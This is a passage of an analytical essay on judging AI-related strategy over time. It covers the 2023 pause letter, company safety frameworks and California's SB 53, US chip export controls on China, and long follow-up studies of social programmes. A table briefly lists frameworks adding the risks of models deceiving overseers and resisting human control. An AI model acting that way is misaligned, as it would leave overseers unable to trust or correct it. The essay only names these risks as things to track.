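
The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals* puts Coxon's departure only days before Amodei's essay. The executives were also under political pressure, with the midterm elections less than two months away and Congress becoming alarmed, and they may have hoped to avoid harsher rules.

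The July break-in can't have caused Anthropic's call in June, and the April announcement of Mythos's abilities can't explain why Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, argued in March for "building the brakes". He meant gaining the option to restrain AI if evidence later showed that it was necessary. He signed the July letter, which asks for much the same thing. So the idea was already circulating among employees before the year's alarming news. The 2023 letter, Grace's essay and many earlier arguments might have helped it reach them.

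The letter's effect on public opinion in 2023 is also hard to isolate. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) studied 5,846 news articles from the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. Media attention to AI rose tenfold afterwards, and journalists linked AI more often with danger. The letter appeared almost four months into the later period, so it may have contributed to the rise but can't have started it. Comparing the weeks just before and after the letter would be more informative, although GPT-4 came out at almost the same time.

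One argument against the early pessimists is that they expected a norm to cascade when it was only emerging. In early 2023, people who wanted to slow AI down risked looking like cranks. Thousands of them said so together by signing the letter, politicians began asking questions, and three years later the heads of four leading developers agreed that AI needed to slow down. On this view, the failure to get a pause within six months was a poor measure of the letter's value.

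The pessimists can reply that those executives moved because their models had become dangerous, which would have happened without the letter. The letter may even have made the executives' job harder. When Anthropic called for a way to pause in June 2026, the Internet Governance Project cited the 2023 letter as a false alarm. That is only one critic, but it is a clearer sign of the letter's influence than anything on the other side of the 2026 debate.

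On present evidence, the pessimists were right about the pause itself, and the letter probably helped a little to get governments' attention in 2023. It could easily have contributed almost nothing to the events of 2026. Early drafts of the July letter and its organisers' messages would show whether the organisers had the 2023 campaign in mind. Comparing the two lists of signers would help less, because people who signed both may have held the same views before either letter. It would be more useful to interview people who refused to sign in 2023 but signed in 2026, and ask what changed their minds.

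### Company safety policies

The second norm began inside a company, when Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. If the models' capabilities outpaced the safeguards, Anthropic would have to stop training more powerful models until the safeguards caught up. OpenAI published its first *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024.

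Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. Governments contributed to this increase from three companies to 16 in under a week, so a cascade may not fully explain it. The British and South Korean governments organised the summit, and Britain had already asked leading developers for their safety policies in 2023. Promising to write a framework is also easier than promising to follow one.

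Companies have since rewritten their rules in both directions.

| Date | Company | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Clearer capability thresholds, but up to six months between tests instead of three | Mixed |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds the risk that a model deceives its overseers | Stronger |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stops tracking persuasion as a severe risk, and may relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | Weaker |
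| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excludes sophisticated insiders from a security standard, days before first applying it | Weaker |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds harmful manipulation and models that resist human control | Stronger |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops the promise to stop alone, and adds regular risk reports and published safety goals | Mixed |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | Requires a safety review before staff can use a new model | Stronger |
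| November 2026 | Anthropic | Tries a 14-day wait before using a new model in AI research | Stronger |

The changes of April 2025 and February 2026 both make safety depend on what rivals do. But OpenAI can use its new freedom only if it confirms that the risks have changed, announces the adjustment publicly and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the world could end up less safe. That may be true, but it was just as true when Anthropic made its promise in 2023.

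A company's written rules are an imperfect guide to its behaviour. In the year that Anthropic gave up its promise to stop even if other developers did not, it held back Mythos and delayed a training run. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard, but it also applied the standard to a model for the first time. Someone who only compared versions of the policy would have missed this restraint, although a company can more easily abandon restraint that no rule requires.

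#### From company policy to law

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for developers of the most capable models to write and follow a safety framework. California's law SB 53, signed that September, requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it and report serious safety incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

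The evidence of influence is much better here than for the 2023 letter. In SB 53's opening findings, California's legislators wrote that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. Anthropic had wanted laws to follow this route. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei thought legislation should start by requiring this transparency from every frontier developer.

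In SB 53, lawmakers copied the duty to write and publish rules but not Anthropic's original promise to stop. Under the law, a company largely decides for itself which risks are acceptable. If it makes an important change to its framework, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This makes it harder for a company to break a promise quietly, but it can still change its framework to promise less.

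Since 2023, the rules that AI companies wrote for themselves have outlasted several of the teams that wrote them, spread to most leading developers and entered the law within about two years. People who predicted from the start that companies would abandon these rules as soon as they became expensive have reason to reconsider. OpenAI's rule about the Critical level also changed how the company handled Astra. Without a written rule, its managers would have had to settle what counted as too dangerous while a decision about the model was pending.

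But the pessimists can point out that Anthropic dropped the most demanding promise in its first policy before that promise forced the company to stop. The remaining rules mostly require companies to test models, write reports and add safeguards. OpenAI took its strictest measures of 2026 after the Hugging Face break-in, when it had little choice but to act.

Both sides are partly right. Companies have kept writing and publishing safety rules for longer than the pessimists expected, but a promise to stop regardless of competitors did not last. A judge in March 2026 would have given more weight to the lost promise, and a judge in September to OpenAI's use of its rule. Their verdicts would differ mainly because of new evidence about the rules' value, and the difference wouldn't show that the rules' overall effect had switched between harmful and helpful. To learn more, a judge should look for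 a case in which a company obeys its own rule and loses its lead as a result, without being prompted by an incident or government order.

Whether voluntary rules displaced stricter law is a separate question. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and the milder SB 53 replaced it. His main stated objection was that SB 1047 regulated models by size and cost without considering how people used them, so the veto is weak evidence that company policies prevented a stricter law. Congress may provide a clearer test. Amodei argues in the passages Mowshowitz quotes that any federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. If Congress instead writes the companies' present practices into law and forbids states to demand more, the voluntary policies will have helped to limit how strict the law can be, and anyone judging those policies would have to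 count the stricter state laws they prevented against them.

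## Judging US chip export controls over short and long horizons

Safety teams and norms may look useless at first and prove valuable later, but US controls on selling AI chips to China could succeed at first and later backfire. The controls probably slowed Chinese developers in the early years, but critics have warned since 2022 that they would push China to build its own chip industry. If they are right, the United States would have less leverage over a more hostile rival.

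### The controls and their changes

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) took effect on 7 October 2022. The bureau (BIS) licenses sensitive exports for the US Commerce Department. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022) describes two aims, denying China advanced chips and keeping it from making them at home, neither of which concerns people losing control of AI. The law firm Thompson Hine (2022) quotes BIS as concerned with chips "used in military applications".

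The rule required licences for advanced chips and the tools that make them. As Berkeley Lab explains, it also covered some products made abroad with American technology and limited what Americans could do for China's chip industry. The US government has changed the controls many times since.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | New thresholds cover chips that Nvidia had slowed just enough to sell in China, such as the H800 | Tighter |
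| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and more chipmaking tools | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule sets up a worldwide licensing system | Tighter |
| May 2025 | BIS says it won't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| September 2025 | Affiliates Rule extends restrictions to companies that blacklisted companies own, but BIS suspends it in November | Tighter, then looser |
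| January 2026 | BIS reviews licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming refusal | Looser |
| November 2026 | Data centres abroad need a licence to rent large amounts of restricted computing power to Chinese companies | Tighter |

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's January rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), also capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the number shipped to US customers.

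The controls had always let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they couldn't import, and the November 2026 rule closed that gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the new licensing threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s. This measure is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS fears that sellers will pass chips on to China, and it formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

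### Effects that arrive at different times

Chinese companies lost little computing power in the first year because they could keep using the chips they had already bought and could legally buy Nvidia's H800 until late 2023. The loss grew as new generations of chips made their older ones less useful.

Smuggling and renting postponed it further. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports SemiAnalysis's estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including cooling and networking, that is about a million H100s. This is one firm's estimate of a trade that people try to hide, but the problem is large enough for Congress to investigate. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that lawmakers are asking whether officials mishandled an inquiry into Nvidia chips diverted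 through Singapore.

Developers short of chips have a reason to find methods that need fewer, which may take a year or two. Building chip factories takes much longer. Damage to relations between the two governments can appear at any time, but it would matter most if they later tried to agree on limits to AI.

A simple calculation shows how these delays could produce a reversal. Suppose that without controls, China would import 100 units of computing power in the first year and make 5 itself, and both amounts would double every year. The controls stop 60% of the imports, but they also make Chinese output triple every year instead of doubling. After *t* years, China is losing 60 × 2ᵗ units a year of imports and gaining 5 × (3ᵗ − 2ᵗ) units a year of its own output. The gain equals the loss when 1.5ᵗ = 13, after about 6.3 years. China's total gain catches up with its total loss after about seven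 and a half years, which would be spring 2030 if counted from October 2022.

If limits on chipmaking tools hold the growth of Chinese output to 2.5-fold a year, the crossover moves to late in year 13. So chip controls create the incentive to build a domestic industry, and tool controls slow its growth. In this example, someone who expects decisive AI in 2028 should expect only the benefit to count, regardless of the tool controls, but someone who sets the end date in 2033 needs to know how well those controls work.

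### What people concluded at four dates

#### The first year

American officials called the 2022 rule a paradigm shift, according to the law firm Steptoe. ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* (2022) predicted "total chaos for a while" and likely damage to China's chip industry, which it said was clearly the goal. Supporters could argue that the United States had acted while China still depended on foreign tools. Critics could answer that American companies would lose sales immediately and that Chinese customers, who had often preferred foreign chips, now had a strong reason to help domestic suppliers improve.

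The export controls of October 2022 can't have caused the large gap between US and Chinese models in May 2023, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 two months before the controls, in August 2022. Stanford University's AI Index, which Fortune (2026) summarises, measures the gap with scores from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. In May 2023, GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. A lead of 300 points means that people prefer the stronger model about 85% of the time.

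#### Huawei's phone

In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese company SMIC. (Smaller numbers mean more advanced manufacturing.) BIS had meant to stop China from making such chips, and critics took the phone as proof that the export controls had failed within a year. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said she had no evidence that China could make such chips at scale. Supporters of the controls added that SMIC was relying on foreign machines it already owned, and that a factory can make small phone chips profitably long before it can make large AI chips in the numbers developers need.

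The supporters had the better argument about AI, since Huawei still couldn't make enough AI chips three years later. The phone was also weak evidence that the controls had provoked a new ability. Most observers learned of this ability from the phone, but analysts at TechInsights had found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022, three months before the rule. The United States had also restricted sales to Huawei since 2019, so much of the Chinese drive for self-reliance started before the 2022 decision.

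#### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes R1 as an efficient, near-frontier model that surprised the world. Critics of the controls could now argue that Chinese developers had nearly caught up despite the restrictions, and that the restrictions might have helped them by forcing them to economise.

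There is some evidence of the second effect. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underneath R1, on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had given slower connections to comply with the 2022 rule. Its engineers made up for some of the lost speed by setting aside part of each chip to manage communication. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a fifth of what GPT-4 took, yet R1 scores about 14 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's index of capabilities.

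But GPT-4 was almost two years old by then, and everyone's methods had improved. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model that came out eleven days after R1, scored slightly higher. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies with far more chips could use them too. Supporters of the controls pointed out that BIS had since closed the loophole that allowed H800 sales, and that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. R1 shows that a good team with a few thousand decent chips could get close to the frontier, but it is much weaker evidence of what the same team would have done with fifty thousand better ones.

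#### Late 2026

Epoch AI, Stanford and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) measure the current gap in different ways. CAISI runs its own tests of Chinese models.

| Comparison | Gap | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and US models, average since 2023 | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Best US and Chinese models in Arena, March 2026 | 39 points | Stanford |
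| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |

An Arena lead of 39 points means that people prefer the American model only about 56% of the time, a big change from 2023. But Arena measures which answers people like, and two models can give equally pleasant answers even if one is much better at long, difficult work. In CAISI's tests, the gap in months has hardly moved. CAISI belongs to the same department as BIS, so it isn't a neutral judge of whether the controls work, though Epoch's average is close to its figure. The four-month gap may be a sign of recent Chinese progress, because the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are mostly Chinese. The Chinese company Moonshot released the largest of them, Kimi K3, in July. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to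 the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published.

If METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is right, each month brings more progress than before, so the gap in capability can grow even if the gap in months stays constant.

China's own chips are improving but scarce. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, expects Huawei to hold about 60% of China's AI chip market by the end of 2026. According to Hart, the 910C runs language models at 60–70% of the H100's speed and does low-precision arithmetic at about a seventh of the speed of Nvidia's newer B300. In March 2025, Epoch AI's survey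 of large AI computing clusters found about 75% of their capacity in the United States and 15% in China, though it covered only a minority of the world's AI chips and would have missed most smuggled ones.

The supporters' best evidence is that Chinese companies still want the restricted chips. They would have little reason to smuggle the equivalent of a million H100s if Huawei could supply them. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that it couldn't meet demand.

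Critics of the controls can point to what happened when the United States offered to sell again. Around the time of the Trump–Xi summit in May 2026, Asia Times reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia H200 chips, but Nvidia had delivered none because Chinese officials were urging companies to use domestic chips. By autumn, Huawei's Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to a Huawei chairman (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). Huawei has also brought its next training chip forward by nine months and, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), is looking at markets such as Malaysia and Egypt.

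The undelivered H200s are the clearest sign so far of the delayed harm critics predicted, because they suggest that lifting the controls no longer restores China's old dependence on US chips. But Chinese officials may have wanted to protect Huawei anyway, and companies that could rent better chips in Singapore had less need of the H200. Still, the controls have probably slowed Chinese AI development. I think there is about an 80% chance that China would have more capable AI in December 2026 if the controls had never existed.

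### Distillation

Another explanation for Chinese progress is *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and anyone judging the controls by the gap between models should account for it. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In September 2026, The Next Web reported, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". An unnamed US official told Reuters in November that the government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

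If the unnamed official is right about distillation, a narrowing gap is poor evidence that the chip controls have failed. Distillation would help Chinese developers with or without the controls, and it lets them benefit from chips they don't own, because the stronger model produces its answers on American hardware. It would also be a poor way to overtake American developers, since it requires a stronger model to learn from. But US officials have an interest in this explanation, since the narrowing gap might otherwise count against their policy. Distillation also can't explain all of the progress, because DeepSeek's published engineering methods work and other developers have used them.

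If American companies blocked distillation while the supply of chips stayed the same, and Chinese models fell further behind within a few months, that would show distillation had mattered a lot. But the remote-access rule takes full effect in February 2027, so a wider gap next year could result from either the rule or the block on distillation. Unpublished tests would also help distinguish the explanations, since a model that imitates another's answers should do worse on unfamiliar problems than on well-known benchmarks.

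### Slowing China, leading China and lowering risk

People judge the controls partly by whether they slow Chinese AI and partly by whether they protect the American lead. The controls could slow Chinese AI without protecting the lead, because the lead also depends on how fast American companies move, and those companies lose money when they can't sell to China. AIAIAI.FYI cites SemiAnalysis's count of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule. If Huawei eventually wins customers in other countries, the United States could keep the best models and still lose influence over what the rest of the world uses. CAISI's earlier evaluation found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones but were contributing to a rapid rise in the global use of Chinese models.

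The effect on global risk could have the opposite sign from both. A longer lead gives American developers time to slow down before a rival catches up, as in Gan's model, but it lowers risk only if they use that time for safety. If they race ahead regardless, the controls may only affect which country builds dangerous AI first. Slower Chinese progress could still help by leaving fewer frontier developers who might make a fatal mistake.

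The controls could also make an agreement to limit AI harder to reach, and they risk retaliation. In October 2025, nine days after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the Affiliates Rule, China announced broad restrictions on exports of rare earths, which many industries need. Three weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed a truce under which China suspended its restrictions for a year, according to Reuters' *Trump-Xi 'amazing' summit brings tactical truce, not major reset* (2025). The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs that suspension to 10 January 2027.

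So far the dispute hasn't stopped the two governments from talking about AI safety. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for it (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). On 19 November, the day the remote-access rule took effect, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Stuttaford (2026), in *Nvidia*, had welcomed the rule as overdue while asking whether China would retaliate, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought it would test the limits of the truce. But guardrails are easier to promise than an agreement that required China to accept limits on computing power while the United States was already restricting its supply.

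A Chinese chip industry would make such an agreement harder to check. As long as nearly all advanced AI chips come from a few companies outside China, inspectors can start from sales records. They would know much less about chips that SMIC makes for Huawei. This harm could come years after the controls had slowed Chinese AI, and it would matter even if Chinese chips never caught up with Nvidia's. But the controls also give the United States something to offer in exchange for verified limits. Their effect on global risk is therefore still unclear, and people who care mostly about that risk can't rely on the more favourable verdict about slowing Chinese AI.

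### A policy that keeps changing

The October 2022 rule lasted about a year and was followed by a series of different policies, so nobody has observed four years of it. Supporters can blame disappointing results on loopholes, weak enforcement and the H200 decision, and say that the controls were never properly tried. Critics can reply that real controls always leak and that politicians will always trade them away, so a perfectly enforced version is irrelevant.

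Both are partly right, and we can settle the question by asking what a well-informed person in October 2022 should have expected. Loopholes and later repairs were predictable. When BIS tightened the rule in 2023, the press already expected further updates at least once a year, so it is fair to count such repairs as part of the original decision. It was much harder to foresee that a later president would approve sales of a better chip than the H800 in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. That change should be judged separately, against the alternative of leaving the rules as they stood in November 2025.

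Without the October 2022 rule, the United States might still have introduced chip controls later, because ChatGPT came out eight weeks after the rule and made the importance of AI chips widely obvious. If similar controls would have followed in late 2023, the 2022 decision only brought them forward by a year. Its benefit would then be one extra year of restrictions, which stockpiles and the H800 made fairly weak, and its harm would be that Chinese companies started work on replacing American chips a year earlier. Starting in 2022 could therefore have been a mistake even if the controls as a whole were a success.

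Comparing the dates of tightening with Chinese progress doesn't solve the problem, because officials often tighten the rules in response to that progress. The October 2023 rule came seven weeks after Huawei's phone, and the November 2026 rule came during a scandal over smuggled chips. Doctors give sicker patients more medicine, so the patients who take the most often do worst, even when the medicine works. Similarly, strict controls could coincide with rapid Chinese advances even if each tightening slowed China down.

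A better comparison uses details of the rules that officials didn't choose in response to Chinese AI. For about a year, for example, Chinese developers could buy the H800, a chip with a fast processor and slow connections, so work that needed fast connections should have suffered more than work that didn't. Researchers could check this by comparing how Chinese and American developers trained models of similar size. That would let them measure one effect of the original rule without having to explain everything that happened to Chinese AI over the next four years.

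## Using early indicators and long follow-up studies

The chip controls are four years old, and some of their most important effects may still be years away. Many researchers who study job training, housing, preschool or medicine have gone back to the same people years or decades later and compared them with a control group, so we can check how often an early result had the wrong sign. Their work also helps show when an *early indicator*, something measurable soon, is a good guide to a later outcome.

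### Job programmes

*What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) combined 207 evaluations of programmes that help people find work through training, job-search help or subsidised jobs. The evaluations were not chosen for having surprising results. On average, the programmes raised participants' employment rate by 1.6 percentage points up to about a year after the programmes ended, 5.4 points at around two years and 8.7 points at around three. A few very successful programmes pull these averages up, and the medians are 1.0, 3.0 and 4.9 points.

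The figures for each date come from different sets of studies, so the rise could simply mean that researchers kept following the better programmes. When Card and colleagues tracked individual programmes over time to address this, effects still grew between the first and second dates but hardly changed between the second and third. Training programmes account for most of the growth. People on a course often stop looking for work, which puts them behind at first (economists call this lock-in), but they catch up later if the course taught them something useful. Job-search help pushes people into work quickly and has much the same effect at every date.

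An appendix to the paper counts how often the result changed for the same programme and kind of participant. One hundred cases have results at both the first and the last date. "Clear" means statistically significant.

| Result within about a year | Cases | Clear benefit at about three years | No clear effect | Clear harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear benefit | 39 | 72% | 23% | 5% |
| No clear effect | 39 | 46% | 51% | 3% |
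| Clear harm | 22 | 32% | 55% | 14% |

About nine of the 100 cases went from a clear effect in one direction to a clear effect in the other, seven from harm to benefit and two from benefit to harm. Between the first and second dates, about ten of 225 cases reversed, all from harm to benefit. An early benefit was fairly dependable in these studies, but an early harm wasn't. If a government had closed every programme that did clear harm at first, about a third of them would have been clearly helping people two years later.

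The count excludes changes of sign that were too small to be statistically clear, and it stops at about three years. It also uses employment at each date, whereas judging a programme depends on its cumulative effect. If a course lowers employment by 5 points for a year and then raises it by 3 points, the gains don't make up for the lost work until two years and eight months after the course began.

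### Four longer follow-ups

#### Moving to Opportunity

Between 1994 and 1998, the US housing department enrolled 4,604 poor families from public housing in five cities. A lottery gave some of them a voucher that they could at first use only in neighbourhoods with a poverty rate below 10%. Others got an ordinary housing voucher or no voucher. Early studies found that moving made adults healthier and happier but did not raise the earnings of adults or older children.

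*The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016) used tax records to follow the children into adulthood. Those who were under 13 at the time of the lottery earned $1,624 a year more in their mid-twenties if their family had been offered the restricted voucher. Of these families, 48% used the voucher, which implies a gain of about $3,477 a year, or 31%, for the children who moved. Children who were 13 to 18 at the time of the lottery earned $967 a year less if their family had been offered the voucher, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

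Chetty and colleagues suggest that moving disrupts a child's life once, while every year in a better neighbourhood helps a little. The younger children were 8 on average and the older ones 15. If the benefit is proportional to the years left before 18, a straight line through the two results puts the break-even age at about 12 and a half. This estimate is rough because the experiment can't separate the benefit of a longer stay from the possibility that moving is harder on teenagers.

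The evidence for the later gain came mostly from children whose earnings nobody could have measured before. When Chetty and colleagues used only data up to 2008 and didn't separate the children by age, they found no effect either. To find the gain, they had to wait for later data and look at younger children separately. They had decided to look for larger gains among younger children before they returned to the data, because of an earlier study of more than five million families. This made it less likely that they had found a false pattern by picking a group after the fact.

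#### Preschool in Tennessee

In 2009 and 2010, 79 state preschool sites in Tennessee had more applicants than places and chose among them at random. *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) followed 2,990 of the applicants, all from low-income families. *Scaling up Pre-k Statewide* (Farran, Lipsey and Durkin, 2021) reports that the children who attended were ahead by 0.32 standard deviations at the end of the preschool year, enough to move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. The other children caught up by the end of kindergarten, and Brookings' *Expectations of sustained effects from scaled up pre-K* reports that they overtook the preschool group in second and third grade.

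By sixth grade, the children who had attended preschool were behind by 0.24 standard deviations in English and 0.33 in mathematics. More of them had broken school rules, and more were in special education. The early tests covered only the 1,076 children whose parents had agreed to individual testing. Within that smaller group, the preschool attendees were also behind in sixth grade, by 0.16 to 0.23 standard deviations depending on the subject, so the change in sample does not by itself explain why the early and late results differ.

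Durkin and colleagues offer their explanations tentatively. Preschool teachers concentrate on skills that have a ceiling, such as naming letters, and other children soon learn these in kindergarten. This would explain why the lead disappeared, but not why the children fell behind. One possible reason they fell behind is that a class of 20 four-year-olds needs so much control by adults that the children don't learn to control themselves. The schools and teachers the two groups had later did not differ significantly, so they don't explain it. The special-education result may be partly because most preschool classes were in elementary schools, where staff had an extra year to notice a child's difficulties.

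The Tennessee result could change again. Institute for Family Studies' *Pre-K Can Be Bad for Some Kids* describes a lottery study of Boston's preschools that found no gain in test scores but more college attendance and less juvenile incarceration. It raises the hope that Tennessee's programme will also look better in another five or ten years. But Education Research Report's *Does universal preschool lead to better academic outcomes?* (2025) describes a lottery study in metropolitan Atlanta in which early gains had mostly faded by the end of kindergarten and some harm appeared by fourth grade. Researchers followed the Tennessee children through high school in a project that ended in June 2025, but the Institute of Education Sciences' *Children's Longitudinal Development from Pre-K through High School as Disrupted by COVID-19* still lists only the sixth-grade paper.

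#### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

The oldest of these experiments, which aimed to prevent crime, began in Massachusetts in the 1930s. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Profile*, describe its sample as 506 underprivileged boys aged 5 to 13. The organisers paired similar boys and randomly chose one from each pair to have a counsellor, who visited his family for about five years, arranged tutoring and medical care, and sometimes sent him to summer camp.

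According to Northeastern University, follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no difference in crime between the two groups. In the 1970s, the criminologist Joan McCord traced almost all the participants, by then in their forties. The men who had been given counsellors were more likely to have committed two or more crimes, to have suffered from alcoholism, mental illness or heart trouble, and to have died before 35. *When Interventions Harm* (Dishion, McCord and Poulin, 1999) found the harm concentrated among boys who had gone more than once to summer camp, where they may have encouraged one another's bad behaviour.

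Some of this harm can't have been visible in 1956, when most of the men were in their twenties and few had had time to develop heart trouble. Some may have existed already but been too small to detect among 506 people. McCord also compared the groups on many outcomes, so a few of the differences may be due to chance. In 2019, after most of the men had died, Welsh and colleagues found no clear difference in mortality between the groups.

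#### Grants in Uganda

In 2008, the Ugandan government invited groups of young adults in the country's north to apply for money to learn a trade and start working in it. It chose at random among 535 eligible groups and gave the winners about $400 per person, roughly a year's income. *Generating Skilled Self-Employment in Developing Countries* (Blattman, Fiala and Martinez, 2014) found that after four years the winners earned 38% more than the control group.

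*The Long-Term Impacts of Grants on Poverty* (2020), by the same researchers, reports that the difference in earnings had disappeared after nine years. The winners had stopped expanding their businesses, while the control group had raised its income through small businesses and casual work. The winners still owned more and were more likely to practise a skilled trade. Projecting the four-year gain over a lifetime would have correctly shown that the grants helped, but greatly overestimated how much.

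### Reversal and fading

An effect *fades* when it shrinks towards zero. Fading doesn't undo what has already happened, so the running total stops growing but keeps its sign. If a programme brings a gain of 10 units a year for four years and then nothing, its total stays at 40. Even a reversal in the yearly effect may not change the overall verdict. If the gain instead turned into a loss of 2 units a year, the total would take another 20 years to reach zero, and for a decision about AI the end date would probably come first.

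| Study | What changed | Did the running total change sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving to Opportunity, children under 13 | A gain in earnings became measurable | Probably not, since they had hardly earned anything before |
| Tennessee preschool | A gain in test scores became a loss | Test scores don't add up over time, so there is no total to check |
| Cambridge-Somerville | Harm appeared after two studies that found none | Perhaps from about zero to negative |
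| Uganda's grants | A gain in earnings faded | No, it stayed positive |

Only Tennessee's result changed from a clear effect in one direction to a clear effect in the other. The measure used matters mainly for what it predicts about the children's later lives.

People tend to remember the studies whose results changed, so reversals seem more common than they are. Suppose 200 programmes have long follow-ups and 10 of them reverse. If all 10 become well known, along with about one in twenty of the rest, about half of the well-known cases will be reversals, even though the true rate is 5%. Durkin and colleagues write that almost all early childhood programmes show gains at first and that almost all those gains fade substantially. They knew of no other long-term randomised study of a statewide preschool programme, so theirs is weak evidence of how often such programmes reverse. New America's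 *How to Make Sense of the Latest Tennessee Pre-K Study* also warned against treating one state's programme from 2009 and 2010 as a verdict on preschool in general.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because funders rarely pay for follow-ups after 30 years. If the Cambridge-Somerville researchers had stopped in 1956, the programme would now appear to have made no difference. Nobody knows how many other programmes would look worse, or better, with a later follow-up.

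### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

Anyone who judges a strategy decision before its long-term outcome is known must predict that outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) sets out a three-step method for combining several early indicators into one prediction of a late outcome.

1. Find older records of people for whom both the early indicators and the late outcome are known, and work out the average late outcome for each combination of indicators.
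2. Use those averages to predict the late outcome of every person in the new trial from that person's early indicators. The predicted value is the surrogate index.
3. Compare the average index in the treated group with the average in the control group.

If *S* stands for the early indicators and *Y* for the late outcome, the first step estimates *h*(*S*) = E[*Y* | *S*], and the predicted long-term effect is

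E[*h*(*S*) | treated] − E[*h*(*S*) | control]

Suppose that in the old records, people with a job after 18 months spent 70% of a nine-year period in work, and people without one spent 30%. A new programme raises the share of people with a job after 18 months from 40% to 50%. The average index is then 46% in the control group and 50% in the treated group, so the predicted long-term effect is 4 percentage points.

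The prediction is right only under three assumptions. The treated and control groups must be comparable, which assigning people by lottery makes likely. The relation between the indicators and the outcome must be the same in the old records as in the new trial. And the programme must affect the late outcome only through the indicators, so that two people with the same early indicators have the same prospects whether or not they took part. This last assumption, called surrogacy, is more plausible with several indicators, because each may capture an effect of the programme that the others miss.

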